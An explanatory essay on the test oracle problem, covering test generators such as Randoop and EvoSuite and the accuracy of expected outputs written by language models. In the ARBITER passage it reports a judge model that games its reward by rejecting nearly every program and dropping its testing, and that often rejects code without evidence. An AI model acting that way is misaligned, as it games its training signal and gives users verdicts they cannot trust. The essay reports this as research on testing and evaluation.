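# The test oracle problem and what it teaches about code tests written by language models

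## The oracle problem and judges that write their own tests

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's observed behaviour is acceptable. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct behaviour for a given input. Software engineers have worked on it since the 1970s, and it has come up again because language models now judge programs by writing tests and running the programs on them. A model that writes a test has to supply both the input and the correct behaviour for that input.

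A unit test, the smallest kind of test, is a few lines of code that check one function. It consists of an input to the function, an execution, which is the call itself, and an assertion, which states what must be true after the code has run. For example, suppose the function `median(xs)` should return the middle value of a list of numbers, or the mean of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A Python test for it might be `assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2`. The list is the input, the call to `median` is the execution, and the comparison with 2 is the assertion. The test passes if the comparison holds.

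Now suppose a programmer writes the function as `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`. This sorts the list and takes the element at half its length, rounded down, with positions counted from zero. For a list of odd length, that element is the median. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, it is the element at position 2, so the function returns 3 where the specification requires 2.5. The answer 3 is wrong only because of the specification. Python's standard library has a function, `median_high`, that deliberately returns the larger of the two middle values.

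A machine can easily generate lists to test `median`. The hard part is determining the expected value for the assertion. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) reviewed nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically. They found large advances, but none that dealt with checking what the program returns for those inputs.

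The term "test oracle" reportedly goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), which describes situations in which testing can formally prove a program correct and gives statistics on how often different testing strategies reveal errors. Both require a method for telling wrong output from right. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) considers programs for which nobody has such a method. People write many programs to find answers they don't already have, and they can't always check the results independently. For example, a person can check the median of four numbers by eye, but not the median of ten million sensor readings.

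Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine, which is always between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong. Similarly, the median of a list cannot be below its smallest element or above its largest. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, a test of this rule rejects an answer of 7 but accepts the faulty answer of 3.

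### Oracles in symbols

Barr and colleagues base their definitions on "test activities". A stimulus is anything that can change the behaviour of the program under test, including its explicit input, its configuration and the contents of a database. A response is anything a tester can observe, from the returned value to the running time. A practical test is a sequence in which at least one stimulus is followed by at least one observation, such as calling `median` on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and observing a 3.

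Write T for the set of all such sequences. An oracle D is then a partial function

D : T → {true, false}

where true means that D accepts the behaviour. "Partial" means that D need not have a verdict on everything. The assertion `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` gives a verdict on one list and none on any other, and in this respect it is like nearly every test that anyone writes.

To say how good an oracle is, one needs something to compare it with. Barr and colleagues use the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that has a verdict on every sequence and is always right. In all but trivial cases nobody can know G. It exists to make two definitions possible:

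- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever D accepts is in fact correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): D accepts whatever is in fact correct.

An oracle is unsound if it accepts wrong behaviour (a false pass) and incomplete if it rejects correct behaviour (a false fail). On a literal reading, an oracle is also incomplete if it gives no verdict on some correct behaviour, so a handful of unit tests is never complete for a whole program. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the older names from decision theory for these mistakes, miss and false alarm. It concludes that oracles are heuristics, which help a tester to decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision.

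An oracle can easily have either property alone. One that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. The range rule for the median is complete, since a true median always lies between the smallest and largest elements, but it is badly unsound. Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot in general have both properties, and that partly correct oracles are still worth using.

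Recent work on language models uses "sound" differently from the older testing literature. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, call a test "sound" when a known correct solution passes it. The older term for this is closer to "complete", meaning that the test does not reject correct behaviour. The difference hardly matters for an assertion that names one exact value. If the correct program returns that value, every other value is wrong, so the test is both sound and complete on its one input. A looser assertion can be complete without being sound in the older sense. For example, `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) > 0` passes on a correct program, but also on one that returns 3 or 900.

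Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, D̃, which returns a number between 0 and 1 in place of a plain yes or no. It is probabilistically sound if

P(D̃(w) = 1) > ½ + ε ⇒ G(w)

and probabilistically complete if the implication runs the other way, where ε is some margin large enough to matter. The idea is that an oracle which beats a coin flip by a real margin can give as much confidence as one likes, if one asks it often enough about the same sequence w. The condition has to hold for each w separately, though. Suppose an oracle is right about nine lists in ten but nearly always wrong about lists of even length. Its average is excellent, and it fails the definition. Asking it again about `[1, 2, 3, 4]` mostly gets the same mistake back.

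### Where the right answer comes from

The survey sorts oracles by what they draw on. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 concern specified oracles, 245 derived ones and 76 implicit ones. The other 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a human has to judge.

A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, a description in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. One of the earliest systems, DAISTS, used equations. For a stack (a pile of items where the last one in is the first one out), an equation might be that pushing an item on and then popping one off gives back the original stack, as long as the stack was not full. The oracle runs the operations in the real program and compares the result with the one the equation requires. If they differ, there is a fault in the program or in the equation. Most software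 has no formal specification, which limits this approach. Where one exists, it may be so abstract that comparing its results with concrete output takes considerable work.

Derived oracles take their information from other available sources, such as documentation, records of past runs or another version of the program. The best-known case is regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what used to work and assumes that the previous version was right. A regression oracle is an expected result recorded from the program's present behaviour, and tools such as Randoop and EvoSuite produce these in bulk. Other derived oracles include pseudo-oracles, which are separately written programs for the same task, and metamorphic relations, which are rules that link the outputs for related inputs. Ordinary prose documentation is also a source of derived oracles. It tends to be incomplete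 and ambiguous, but developers are more likely to write it than a formal specification.

An implicit oracle can be used without knowing what the program is for. A crash is nearly always an error, and so is a memory leak or a deadlock (two processes each waiting forever for the other). Fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random inputs until something breaks, relies on implicit oracles. They take little effort to use and apply to almost any software, but they can't detect plausible wrong answers. The faulty median never crashes on a non-empty list of numbers, so an implicit oracle will accept its wrong answers.

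When none of this is available, a person has to look at the output and judge whether it is correct. Research on the human oracle is mostly about reducing that person's effort, with fewer and shorter tests or with inputs that make sense to a reader. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people judged test strings faster and more accurately when a small statistical language model had been used to make the strings more readable. They also describe an attempt to have online crowd workers do the judging, which was feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A language model that writes tests needs similar information, and a task description with little detail may not provide it.

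Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, have since revised this classification after reviewing 83 studies. They distinguish a model that writes an oracle, for example as assertions, from a model that acts as one by judging the output. In both cases, they ask what could be cited to justify the verdict. Most of their answers match a category in the older survey, though some boundaries differ. For example, they count a plain-language description of the task as a specification, whereas Barr and colleagues put prose documentation among the derived sources. One answer, the model's own knowledge from training with no external source to support it, has no counterpart in the older survey. Just over half of the studies they reviewed use no specification to reach verdicts.

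Two identical assertions can therefore deserve different amounts of trust. A model may write `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` because the task text asks for the mean of the two middle values, or because that is what "median" usually means. Both reasons give the right answer here. If the task had asked for the larger middle value, a model relying on the usual meaning would still have written 2.5, and a reader could not have detected the error from the assertion alone.

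### How a test-writing judge works

A test-writing judge is a language model that writes tests for code and scores the code by its results on them. It starts with the text of a task and one or more candidate programs, usually several attempts at the same task. It uses the text to write tests, each with an input and an expected output. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, then runs the candidates and records which tests each one passes. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of this method. With N candidates and M tests, there are N × M results, where r(i, j) is 1 if candidate i passes test j and 0 if it fails. The score of candidate i is the sum of its results over all M tests, and the judge picks the candidate with the highest score.

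In this procedure, only the expected outputs raise the oracle problem, since execution and counting are mechanical. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two small open models proposed expected outputs that matched those of a panel of accepted solutions only 28% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the set of problems.

Designs differ in what the model is given when it writes tests. Ma and colleagues give it a candidate solution as well as the question. Xu and colleagues have it write tests for each candidate in turn, with that candidate's code in view, and then run every candidate on the whole pool of tests. Seeing the code helps a model target likely weak points, but the code also becomes a second possible source of expected outputs. A model that works out what `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` returns for four numbers will get 3, and may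 write that down as the expected answer.

In Xu and colleagues' system, the same model writes both the candidates and the tests, contrary to the old advice to keep the tester separate from the developer. Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with first seeing the need for this separation. In his scheme, the developer writes the assertions and the tester checks them.

Some judges must assess a program without others to compare it with. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARBITER, a judge of this kind for competitive programming, where contestants solve set problems by writing programs that must pass hidden official tests. ARBITER reads the problem statement and one program, and it can write and run any tests in a sandbox, but it never sees the official tests or a reference solution. It then returns a verdict. If it rejects the program for anything other than a failure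 to compile, it also returns a description of the suspected fault and a small generator that prints an input meant to break the program.

One valid input on which a program demonstrably fails is enough to reject it. If a judge searches and finds no such input, the program may still be wrong, because it could fail on an input the judge didn't try.

Deng and colleagues ran into a practical form of this problem when they trained the model. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the model could get a high reward by rejecting nearly everything, and it largely stopped testing. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to fewer than one, while its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then gave only 0.05 out of a possible 1.00 for a correct rejection alone, and 0.75 for an input that really broke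 the program. They had to give the full reward for a correct acceptance without any evidence, since no single input can show that a program is correct.

Even after this training, ARBITER rejected many programs without producing an input that broke them. On 1,046 faulty programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests, it rejected 83.4% and produced a valid breaking input for 50.7%. The rejections were all correct, but for about a third of the programs the verdict rested only on the model's assessment of the code, and a user who asked for proof would have received an input that didn't prove the fault. Deng and colleagues checked each input against a reference solution, so both training and evaluation depended on an outside oracle that the judge itself does not have.

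### One fault and four kinds of test

A single test's contribution to a score depends on how it behaves on a faulty program and on a correct one. There are four combinations, which Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) name in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. The median function gives an example of each.

| Test | Faulty program | Correct program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
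| `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | returns 2, passes | returns 2, passes | weak |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` | returns 3, fails | returns 2.5, passes | fault-revealing |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | returns 3, passes | returns 2.5, fails | fault-enforcing |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2` | returns 3, fails | returns 2.5, fails | invalid |

The weak test's assertion is correct, but its input doesn't expose the fault, because the faulty program returns the right median for `[1, 2, 3]`. Some even-length lists also fail to expose it. For example, `median([1, 2, 2, 5]) == 2` is a weak test because the two middle values are equal, so taking the larger one gives the same result as taking their mean.

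The fault-enforcing test makes both errors defined above. It accepts the faulty program's output of 3, which is a false pass, and rejects the correct answer, 2.5, which is a false fail. The invalid test also rejects 2.5. It correctly rejects 3, but only because it expects a different wrong number.

Two recent studies separate these failures by distinguishing tests that trigger a fault from tests that detect it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs on it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) points out that a test can trigger a fault and still miss it when the oracle is incorrect. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) counts a fault as detected only if the test fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. All three tests on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` trigger the median fault, but only the one that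 expects 2.5 detects it. The gap between faults triggered and faults detected on the same inputs measures how many faults the tests miss because their assertions are wrong.

A test's class depends on the fault it is judged against. `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` is weak against the code above, but it reveals the fault in a program that doesn't sort the list and so returns 1, the middle element. The invalid test in the table would be fault-enforcing against a program that returns the smaller of the two middle values.

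For a judge that compares candidates by counting passes, the arithmetic is short. A weak test adds a point to both the correct and the faulty candidate, and an invalid test adds a point to neither. Only the other two classes can separate them, so the correct candidate's lead equals the number of fault-revealing tests minus the number of fault-enforcing ones. Imagine a judge that writes ten tests for `median`, of which seven are weak, one reveals the fault and two enforce it. Eight of its ten expected values are right. It still prefers the faulty program, by nine points to eight. (For a judge that scores one candidate by the share of tests it passes, invalid tests do harm too, since they drag down a correct program.)

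Counting passes can work even when many tests are wrong, because a wrong expected value usually matches no candidate's output. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its scoring rule on the assumption that incorrect tests rarely favour incorrect solutions. It lists cases where this assumption can fail, including ambiguous tasks and tasks with only two possible outputs. If a function can return only yes or no, and the faulty program returns the wrong one, then a test with the wrong expected value must agree with the faulty program. In terms of the four classes, every mistaken test on such an input enforces the fault, and none is merely invalid. The median has many possible wrong answers, so a random mistake in the expected value probably won't harm the comparison, but a value copied from the candidate's own behaviour will.

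Sorting tests into these classes requires a correct program, which researchers have but a judge in practice does not. A judge with two candidates sees that one returns 2.5 and the other 3, and that its test passes on only one of them. It would see the same result whether the test revealed the fault or enforced it. Deng and colleagues note that an input on which two programs disagree shows that their behaviour differs, "but not which program is wrong."

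## Generated inputs with recorded outputs: Randoop and EvoSuite

Tools that generate unit tests also have to work without a correct program to compare against. Randoop and EvoSuite, two of the best known, write tests for compiled classes with no specification and almost no help from a person. Both were built for Java, and Randoop also handles Microsoft's .NET. They search for inputs in very different ways, but both have little except the code itself to base expected results on. A judge that reads a candidate before writing its tests is in the same position.

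### Randoop: random calls with feedback

A test of object-oriented code usually needs several calls in a row. To test removal from a list, for example, it must first create the list and put something in it. Most call sequences chosen blindly are useless. Pacheco, Lahiri and colleagues (2007), in *Feedback-directed Random Test Generation*, give the example of a call to `sqrt(-1)`. If the function does not accept negative numbers, a longer test that goes on to take the logarithm of the result is a waste of time. Their tool, Randoop, therefore runs every sequence as soon as it has built it, and the outcome determines what it builds next. It repeats four steps, by default for two minutes:

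1. It picks a public method at random and looks for arguments. Numbers, characters and truth values come from a small fixed pool that includes −1, 0, 1, 'a' and true. Objects come from sequences that it built earlier, and if none of those yields the right type, it passes null. It then joins the earlier sequences together and adds the new call at the end.
2. It drops the new sequence if it already has the same one under other variable names. Otherwise it runs it.
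3. After each call it checks a set of contracts, which are general rules that should hold for any class.
4. If a contract fails, it reports the sequence as a failing test. If a call throws an exception that breaks no contract, it discards the sequence. Any other sequence becomes a passing test, and the objects in it become material for longer sequences, apart from nulls and objects equal to one that Randoop already has.

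Randoop normally appends one call to the chosen method, but one time in ten it appends up to a hundred. This helps it reach code that runs only after many repeated calls, such as the code that makes room in a container when it is full.

The contracts are Randoop's main oracle. The default ones for Java require that a method throw no null-pointer exception unless it received a null, that no assertion inside the code fail, that every object equal itself, and that three basic methods, `equals`, `hashCode` and `toString`, throw no exceptions. These are implicit oracles. In one test of Sun's Java 1.5 library, Randoop put a plain object in a list, made a sorted set from the list, wrapped the set in a read-only view and checked whether the view was equal to itself. The check returned false. The test revealed a second error, because the sorted set should have rejected an object it had no way to sort.

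Pacheco and colleagues ran Randoop on 14 widely used libraries totalling 780,000 lines of code. Of 208,503 generated tests, 4,200 broke a contract. Many of these failed after a call to the same method, so the researchers kept one test per method and inspected the resulting 424 by hand. They judged that 254 revealed an error, and counted 210 distinct errors. The other 170 used a library in a way it did not allow, or hit behaviour that its documentation described as normal. With the feedback switched off, the same generator found 60 errors. A model checker, which explores possible call sequences systematically, ran out of memory on every Java library without reporting any errors.

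A contract violation was much more likely to be an error in the .NET Framework than in the Java libraries. All 192 inspected tests from the five .NET libraries revealed errors, compared with 58 of 219 from the eight Java libraries. Microsoft's design guidelines require every public method to respect these contracts, so a violation in .NET is an error by definition. For Java, the researchers counted a violation as an error only if it contradicted the documentation. The checks were nearly the same, but how often a failure meant an error depended on whether a specification required the behavior being checked.

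The faulty median breaks none of these contracts, so Randoop would keep a call to it on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` as a passing test.

### EvoSuite: evolving a whole suite

In *Evolutionary Generation of Whole Test Suites*, Fraser and Arcuri (2011) consider faults that no automatic oracle can detect. A person has to check every output to find these faults, so the test suite must be short. EvoSuite therefore searches for the smallest suite that covers every branch of the code. A branch is one of the two outcomes of a condition, such as the condition in an `if` statement.

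Earlier tools mostly aimed at one branch at a time. This wastes effort on branches that no input can reach, and the result depends on the order in which the tool tries them. EvoSuite treats the whole suite as the thing to improve. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes. To compare two suites, it computes a fitness for each suite T:

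fitness(T) = |M| − |M_T| + Σ d(b, T), summed over all branches b

M is the set of methods in the class and M_T the set of methods that T executes, so the first two terms count the methods that the suite never calls. Each branch then adds a number between 0 and 1:

- d(b, T) = 0 if the suite takes branch b,
- d(b, T) = ν(d_min) if it does not, but has executed the condition at least twice,
- d(b, T) = 1 otherwise.

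Here d_min is the branch distance, which measures how close the suite came to taking the branch on its best attempt. The function ν(x) = x/(x + 1) maps that distance to the range from 0 to 1. Lower fitness is better, and 0 means the suite covers everything. The condition must run at least twice because a single execution can take only one of its two branches.

Suppose a suite has executed the condition `x >= 10` with x = 2 and x = 5. Both values make the condition false, so the false branch adds nothing to the fitness. The closest attempt at the true branch is x = 5, with a distance of 10 − 5 + k, where k is a constant of at least 1. With k = 1 the distance is 6, and the branch adds 6/7 (about 0.86). If a random change turns the 5 into a 9, the distance falls to 2 and the branch adds 2/3 (about 0.67). Coverage has not changed, but the fitness has improved by 0.19, so the search is more likely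 to keep the 9. At x = 10 the suite takes the branch, which then adds 0. Without the distance, 5 and 9 would score the same, and the search would have to find a value of at least 10 by luck.

In Fraser and Arcuri's experiments, the search starts with 80 suites of two random tests each. To make the next generation, EvoSuite keeps the best suites and picks parents from the population, favouring fitter suites and, among equally fit ones, shorter suites. Three times out of four it applies crossover, which cuts both parents at the same relative point and swaps the pieces. If one parent has four tests, the other has six, and the cut falls in the middle, one child gets the first two tests of the first parent and the last three of the second. The other child gets the rest. Mutation then alters about one test per suite by deleting statements, changing values or calls, or inserting new calls, and sometimes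 adds a new random test. The children replace their parents if the better child is fitter than the better parent, or equally fit with no increase in total length. The search stops at full coverage or after a million executed statements. Finally, EvoSuite removes every statement that is not needed to keep the same coverage.

Fraser and Arcuri compared this with the one-branch-at-a-time strategy on 727 public classes, running each strategy a hundred times per class. EvoSuite tended to reach higher coverage on 357 classes and lower coverage on 81, with no difference on the other 289. In the best case its coverage was 18 times as high.

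The median example shows a limit of this kind of guidance. The programmer forgot the special case for lists of even length, so the faulty version has no `if`. EvoSuite counts a method without conditions as a single branch, so one call with any list brings the fitness to 0. The code has no condition whose distance could steer the search towards lists of even length.

### Recorded outputs as oracles

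The search for coverage yields calls without expected results. *EvoSuite* (2011), Fraser and Arcuri's companion paper on the tool itself, adds assertions. The tool runs each finished test, records what the class does and writes assertions that match, using mutants to choose which observations to keep. Randoop has a similar option. It looks for methods that take no arguments, return a simple value or a string, and have a name like `size` or `toString` or one that starts with `get` or `is`. Such methods probably just report an object's state, so Randoop calls them and records what they return.

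Suppose such a tool runs a program p on an input x, gets y, and writes the assertion `p(x) == y`. If p is deterministic, the assertion will pass when the test is run on p again, whether or not p is correct. For the faulty median, the tool would record `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`.

A test recorded from a faulty program always passes on that program, so of the four classes it can only be weak or fault-enforcing, and it can never reveal the fault. A test recorded from the correct program always passes on the correct program, so it is either weak or fault-revealing. With `[1, 2, 3]`, both versions of the median give a weak test. With `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the faulty version gives a fault-enforcing test and the correct version gives a fault-revealing one, though the tool did the same thing both times.

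In the largest of the early experiments on real faults, *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015) applied Randoop, EvoSuite and a third generator, Agitar, to 357 faults from Defects4J, a collection that pairs faulty versions of real Java programs with the repaired ones. They generated tests from the repaired versions and ran them on the faulty ones. The tools found only about half of the faults.

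Every recorded value in this experiment came from code that a developer had already fixed, so wrong expected results cannot explain the missed faults. Either the tests never triggered the fault, or their assertions did not check anything that the fault had changed. *Paper Reading Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults* (2022), a reader's summary of the study, reports that the researchers generated ten suites for each tool and fault, to allow for chance, and removed tests that also failed on the repaired version. They found that a suite with high coverage did not necessarily cover the fault. Even when a test led to a wrong internal state, it caught the fault only if the error reached an output that an assertion checked. Other faults depended on the date or time, which the tools did not simulate well enough.

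The figure of "about half" therefore applies to tools that had the right answers. A developer checking whether current code is wrong has only that code to work from. Assertions recorded from the faulty code would have caught none of the 357 faults, and only crashes and broken contracts could have revealed any of them.

### Testers who correct the recorded answers

EvoSuite's designers expected a person to read the recorded assertions and correct the wrong ones. Fraser, Staats and colleagues tried this with 49 people, most of them students, in *Does Automated Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2013). They repeated the experiment with another 48 students and reported both experiments in *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (2015).

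Each participant received a Java class with five planted faults, ranging from easy to hard to detect, and had an hour to test it. Comments in the code described what each method should do. Some participants wrote all their tests by hand. The others started from a suite that EvoSuite had generated from the faulty class, and were told to edit the tests to fail wherever they exposed a fault. In the second experiment, everyone tested one class with each method. A fault counted as found if a test in the final suite revealed it. The averages from the second experiment follow, with EvoSuite first and manual testing second in each column.

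| Class | Branch coverage | Faults found, of 5 | Tests that fail on the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Rational | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
| DocType | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| ArrayIntList | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

For Option, a class that represents a command-line option, the tool more than quadrupled coverage, but testers who had the tool found slightly fewer faults. The differences in faults found were not statistically significant in either experiment. The second experiment had only twelve people for each combination of class and method, and the first had fewer, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But a benefit close to the size of the gain in coverage should have been detectable.

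The inputs were mostly good enough to expose the faults. In the first experiment, Fraser and colleagues searched EvoSuite's initial suites for fault-enforcing tests, each of which would detect a planted fault if someone corrected its expected result. The suites could have exposed 3.0 of the five faults in Option, but participants who used them found 0.4. The corresponding figures were 2.9 and a little over 2 for Rational, and 2.6 and 1.0 for DocType.

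Lack of time seems to be part of the reason they did not correct the assertions, even though they had the documentation and knew that the class might be faulty. On Rational, a class for fractions, they spent the first 20 to 30 minutes working out what the generated tests did, at about three minutes per test. The number of wrong tests hardly changed over the hour in the first experiment, and in the second some people reduced it and others did not. Among participants with the tool, those who added more tests of their own tended to find more faults (a rank correlation of 0.72), while those who left more generated tests untouched tended to find fewer (−0.50). These correlations do not show what caused what, since stronger testers might well add and edit more tests and also find more faults.

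An accident in the first experiment shows how much people will accept from a test generator. A configuration mistake kept EvoSuite from loading a helper class that much of DocType depends on. Many calls failed with an error about the missing class, and EvoSuite recorded the error as the expected behaviour. The helper class loaded normally in the participants' own editor, so these tests failed there for a reason unrelated to DocType. No participant noticed the problem. Most deleted some of the tests and spent much of the hour trying to make use of the rest.

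EvoSuite looks clearly useful on only one class, ArrayIntList, a list of whole numbers, and even there the difference was not significant. The class's five faults together meant that adding an element immediately threw an exception. Only one of the twelve people who tested it by hand found any fault. Fraser and colleagues suspect that the others could not find a way to work with such a broken class, while EvoSuite generated calls that covered the code, including some that a person might not have thought of.

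### What recorded outputs are good for

Recorded assertions are regression oracles, and they work for regression testing. They were never meant to find faults in the code they came from. Suppose a project has a correct `median` and a tool has recorded 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. If somebody later simplifies the function to `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`, the test fails because the function now returns 3.

Pacheco and colleagues tried this on three commercial versions of the Java library. Randoop recorded 41,046 tests from Sun's version 1.5. Of these, 25 failed on a trial release of Sun's version 1.6 and 73 failed on IBM's version 1.5. The researchers inspected the 98 failures and traced 44 of them to 12 distinct errors. The large official test suite that every released version must pass had not caught these errors. The other 54 failures were differences that the specification allows.

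The experiments with testers give weaker support. Fraser and colleagues estimated how well the final suites would catch later mistakes by measuring how many mutants each suite killed. In the first experiment, the suites that started from EvoSuite's tests killed 51% of the mutants for the class Option, compared with 38% for the manual suites, but they did worse on the other two classes. In the second, they killed more mutants on three of the four classes, but none of the differences was significant. The researchers concluded that the generated assertions probably checked too little.

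Recorded tests also add maintenance work. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues point out in *How Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Influence Software Maintenance?* that a developer has to decide for each failure whether the program has broken or the test is out of date. A value recorded from a faulty program makes this decision harder. If a tool recorded 3 as the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and somebody fixes the code a year later, the test will fail, and the developer will have to work out that the code is right and the test is wrong.

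### A judge that reads the candidate first

A regression test relies on an earlier decision to accept the program, but a judge has no such decision to rely on because its task is to decide whether to accept the candidate. If it takes its expected values from the candidate's code, its tests are recorded tests, made without running the program. Like EvoSuite's tests, they will pass because their expected values come from the program being tested, unless the model misreads the code.

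Suppose a judge comparing two candidates reads the faulty median and writes ten tests this way, four of which have inputs that trigger the fault. The faulty candidate passes all ten tests, while the correct one passes only six. If eight inputs triggered the fault, the correct candidate would pass only two, so inputs that are better at exposing the fault make the comparison less accurate. A judge scoring only the faulty median would give it full marks in both cases.

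Xu and colleagues' system writes ten tests from each candidate and pools them, so no candidate has an advantage from being the one the model read. But if the model still copies its expected values from the candidates, the pool only measures how much they agree. If four of the ten inputs in each set trigger the fault, one faulty candidate and one correct candidate each pass 16 of the 20 tests. If a second candidate shares the fault, each faulty candidate passes 26 of 30 tests and the correct one passes 22.

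Unlike Randoop and EvoSuite, a language model has the text of the task. It can take 2.5 from there and ignore what the code returns. The participants in Fraser and colleagues' experiments could do the same with the documentation, but they still left many recorded values uncorrected, so access to a specification does not guarantee that a judge will use it. One can measure whether models copy what the code returns. If they do, a model that has read a faulty program should write more fault-enforcing tests on the same tasks than one that has read only the task description.

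## Expected results written by a language model

A language model can work out an expected result without running the program. If the task defines the median of an even-length list as the mean of the two middle values, a model can average 2 and 3 and write `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`. This test fails on the faulty median function, while a test that uses the function's own recorded output as the expected result passes. But the model could also have taken the expected value from the code, documentation or its training, and the assertion doesn't show which source it used.

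### Sources of an expected result

Mughal and Bilal give the example of calling `isLeapYear` on 1900. In the modern calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. Suppose the program under test checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, and so returns true. A model that takes the expected result from the code will write true, while one that takes it from documentation with the full rule will write false. If the task says only "return whether the year is a leap year", the model can still write false, but the rule then comes from its training.

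Their review sorts 83 studies by what a person could point to when defending the verdict:

| Source | What supports the verdict | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A description of intended behaviour, such as a requirement or a documentation comment | 35 |
| Implementation | The current code or its existing tests | 17 |
| Model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| Human | Criteria that a person supplies for this one judgment | 7 |
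| Reference program | Another program for the same task | 5 |
| Earlier version | What the program did before a change | 2 |
| Implicit | A crash or malformed output | 0 |

The counts cover only each study's main source, and 61 of the 83 studies also used a second one. Twenty-three of the 35 studies in the first row relied on ordinary language. An instruction such as "write assertions for this method" is not classed as a specification, because it doesn't describe what the method should do. Existing tests are classed as part of the implementation, because the systems in the review use them as a record of what the code does now.

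Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far to trust a verdict. They present this as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates for each source. They also note that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program. The categories are also sometimes hard to tell apart. When the reviewers coded 29 of the studies a second time, they changed the main source they had assigned to four of them, and in two of those cases the new source was the model's own knowledge.

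A prompt often contains several sources, such as a task description, a program and the comments inside it. To find out which one a model follows, researchers have to make the sources conflict, usually by putting a fault in the code. They then check whether the model's expected results match the faulty code or the intended behaviour.

### TOGA and its successors

TOGA, which Dinella, Ryan and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to infer assertions instead of recording them. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) describes how it works. EvoSuite supplies the calls for the test, and a small neural network predicts whether they should throw an exception. If it predicts no exception, a set of rules proposes assertions, and a second network picks the one most likely to be correct. The rules depend heavily on how EvoSuite lays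 out its tests.

Re-evaluations in 2023 found that TOGA produced many false alarms, meaning tests that fail on correct code. A later tool, TOGLL, used larger code models and produced 3.8 times as many correct assertions as TOGA, but about a quarter of its assertions were still false alarms. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) cites a comparison on 142 Java classes between TOGA and AugmenTest, which works from documentation and developers' comments instead of source code. Up to 30% of AugmenTest's oracles were correct, compared with 8.2% of TOGA's.

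### How often the expected value is wrong

Newer models can write a whole test from a task description, both the input and the expected output. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, do this for seven collections of programming problems, then inspected the wrong tests by hand. On HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems, the error was in the expected output in 88.89% of the wrong tests and in the input in the rest. The share with a wrong expected output was at least 79% in every collection.

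These percentages describe only the wrong tests, so they don't show how common wrong tests are. To measure this, Huang and colleagues gave several models 20 fixed inputs per problem and asked only for the expected outputs. GPT-4.1-nano got 72% right on HumanEval, 31% on LiveCodeBench and 14% on ULT, a collection made for evaluating test generation. The slightly larger GPT-4.1-mini got 80%, 46% and 20%. The models saw only the description and the input, so these mistakes cannot come from reading faulty code. A model can misread the task, or understand it and still get the calculation wrong.

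The mistakes also cluster on particular problems. GPT-4.1-mini got all 20 outputs right on 27% of the HumanEval problems. If each output had an independent 80% chance of being right, this would happen on only about 1% of problems (0.8^20). The model must therefore do very well on some problems and badly on others, so extra tests for the hard problems will often be wrong too.

Huang and colleagues then built Nexus, a system that tries to correct the outputs. Four copies of a model review a first set of outputs. One compares them with the wording of the description, one looks for unusual inputs, one checks general properties (for example, that sorting a list keeps all its elements), and one works through a likely algorithm step by step without running it. A fifth copy uses their comments to revise the outputs. The model then writes its own program from the description and runs the assertions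 on it. If an assertion fails, the model gets the error message and revises the assertion, up to five times.

With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised accuracy from 80% to 94% on HumanEval and from 46% to 57% on LiveCodeBench. The discussion alone reached 92% on HumanEval. On TestEval, the discussion alone raised accuracy only from 55% to 59%, while checking against the model's own program alone raised it to 73%. The two together reached 81%.

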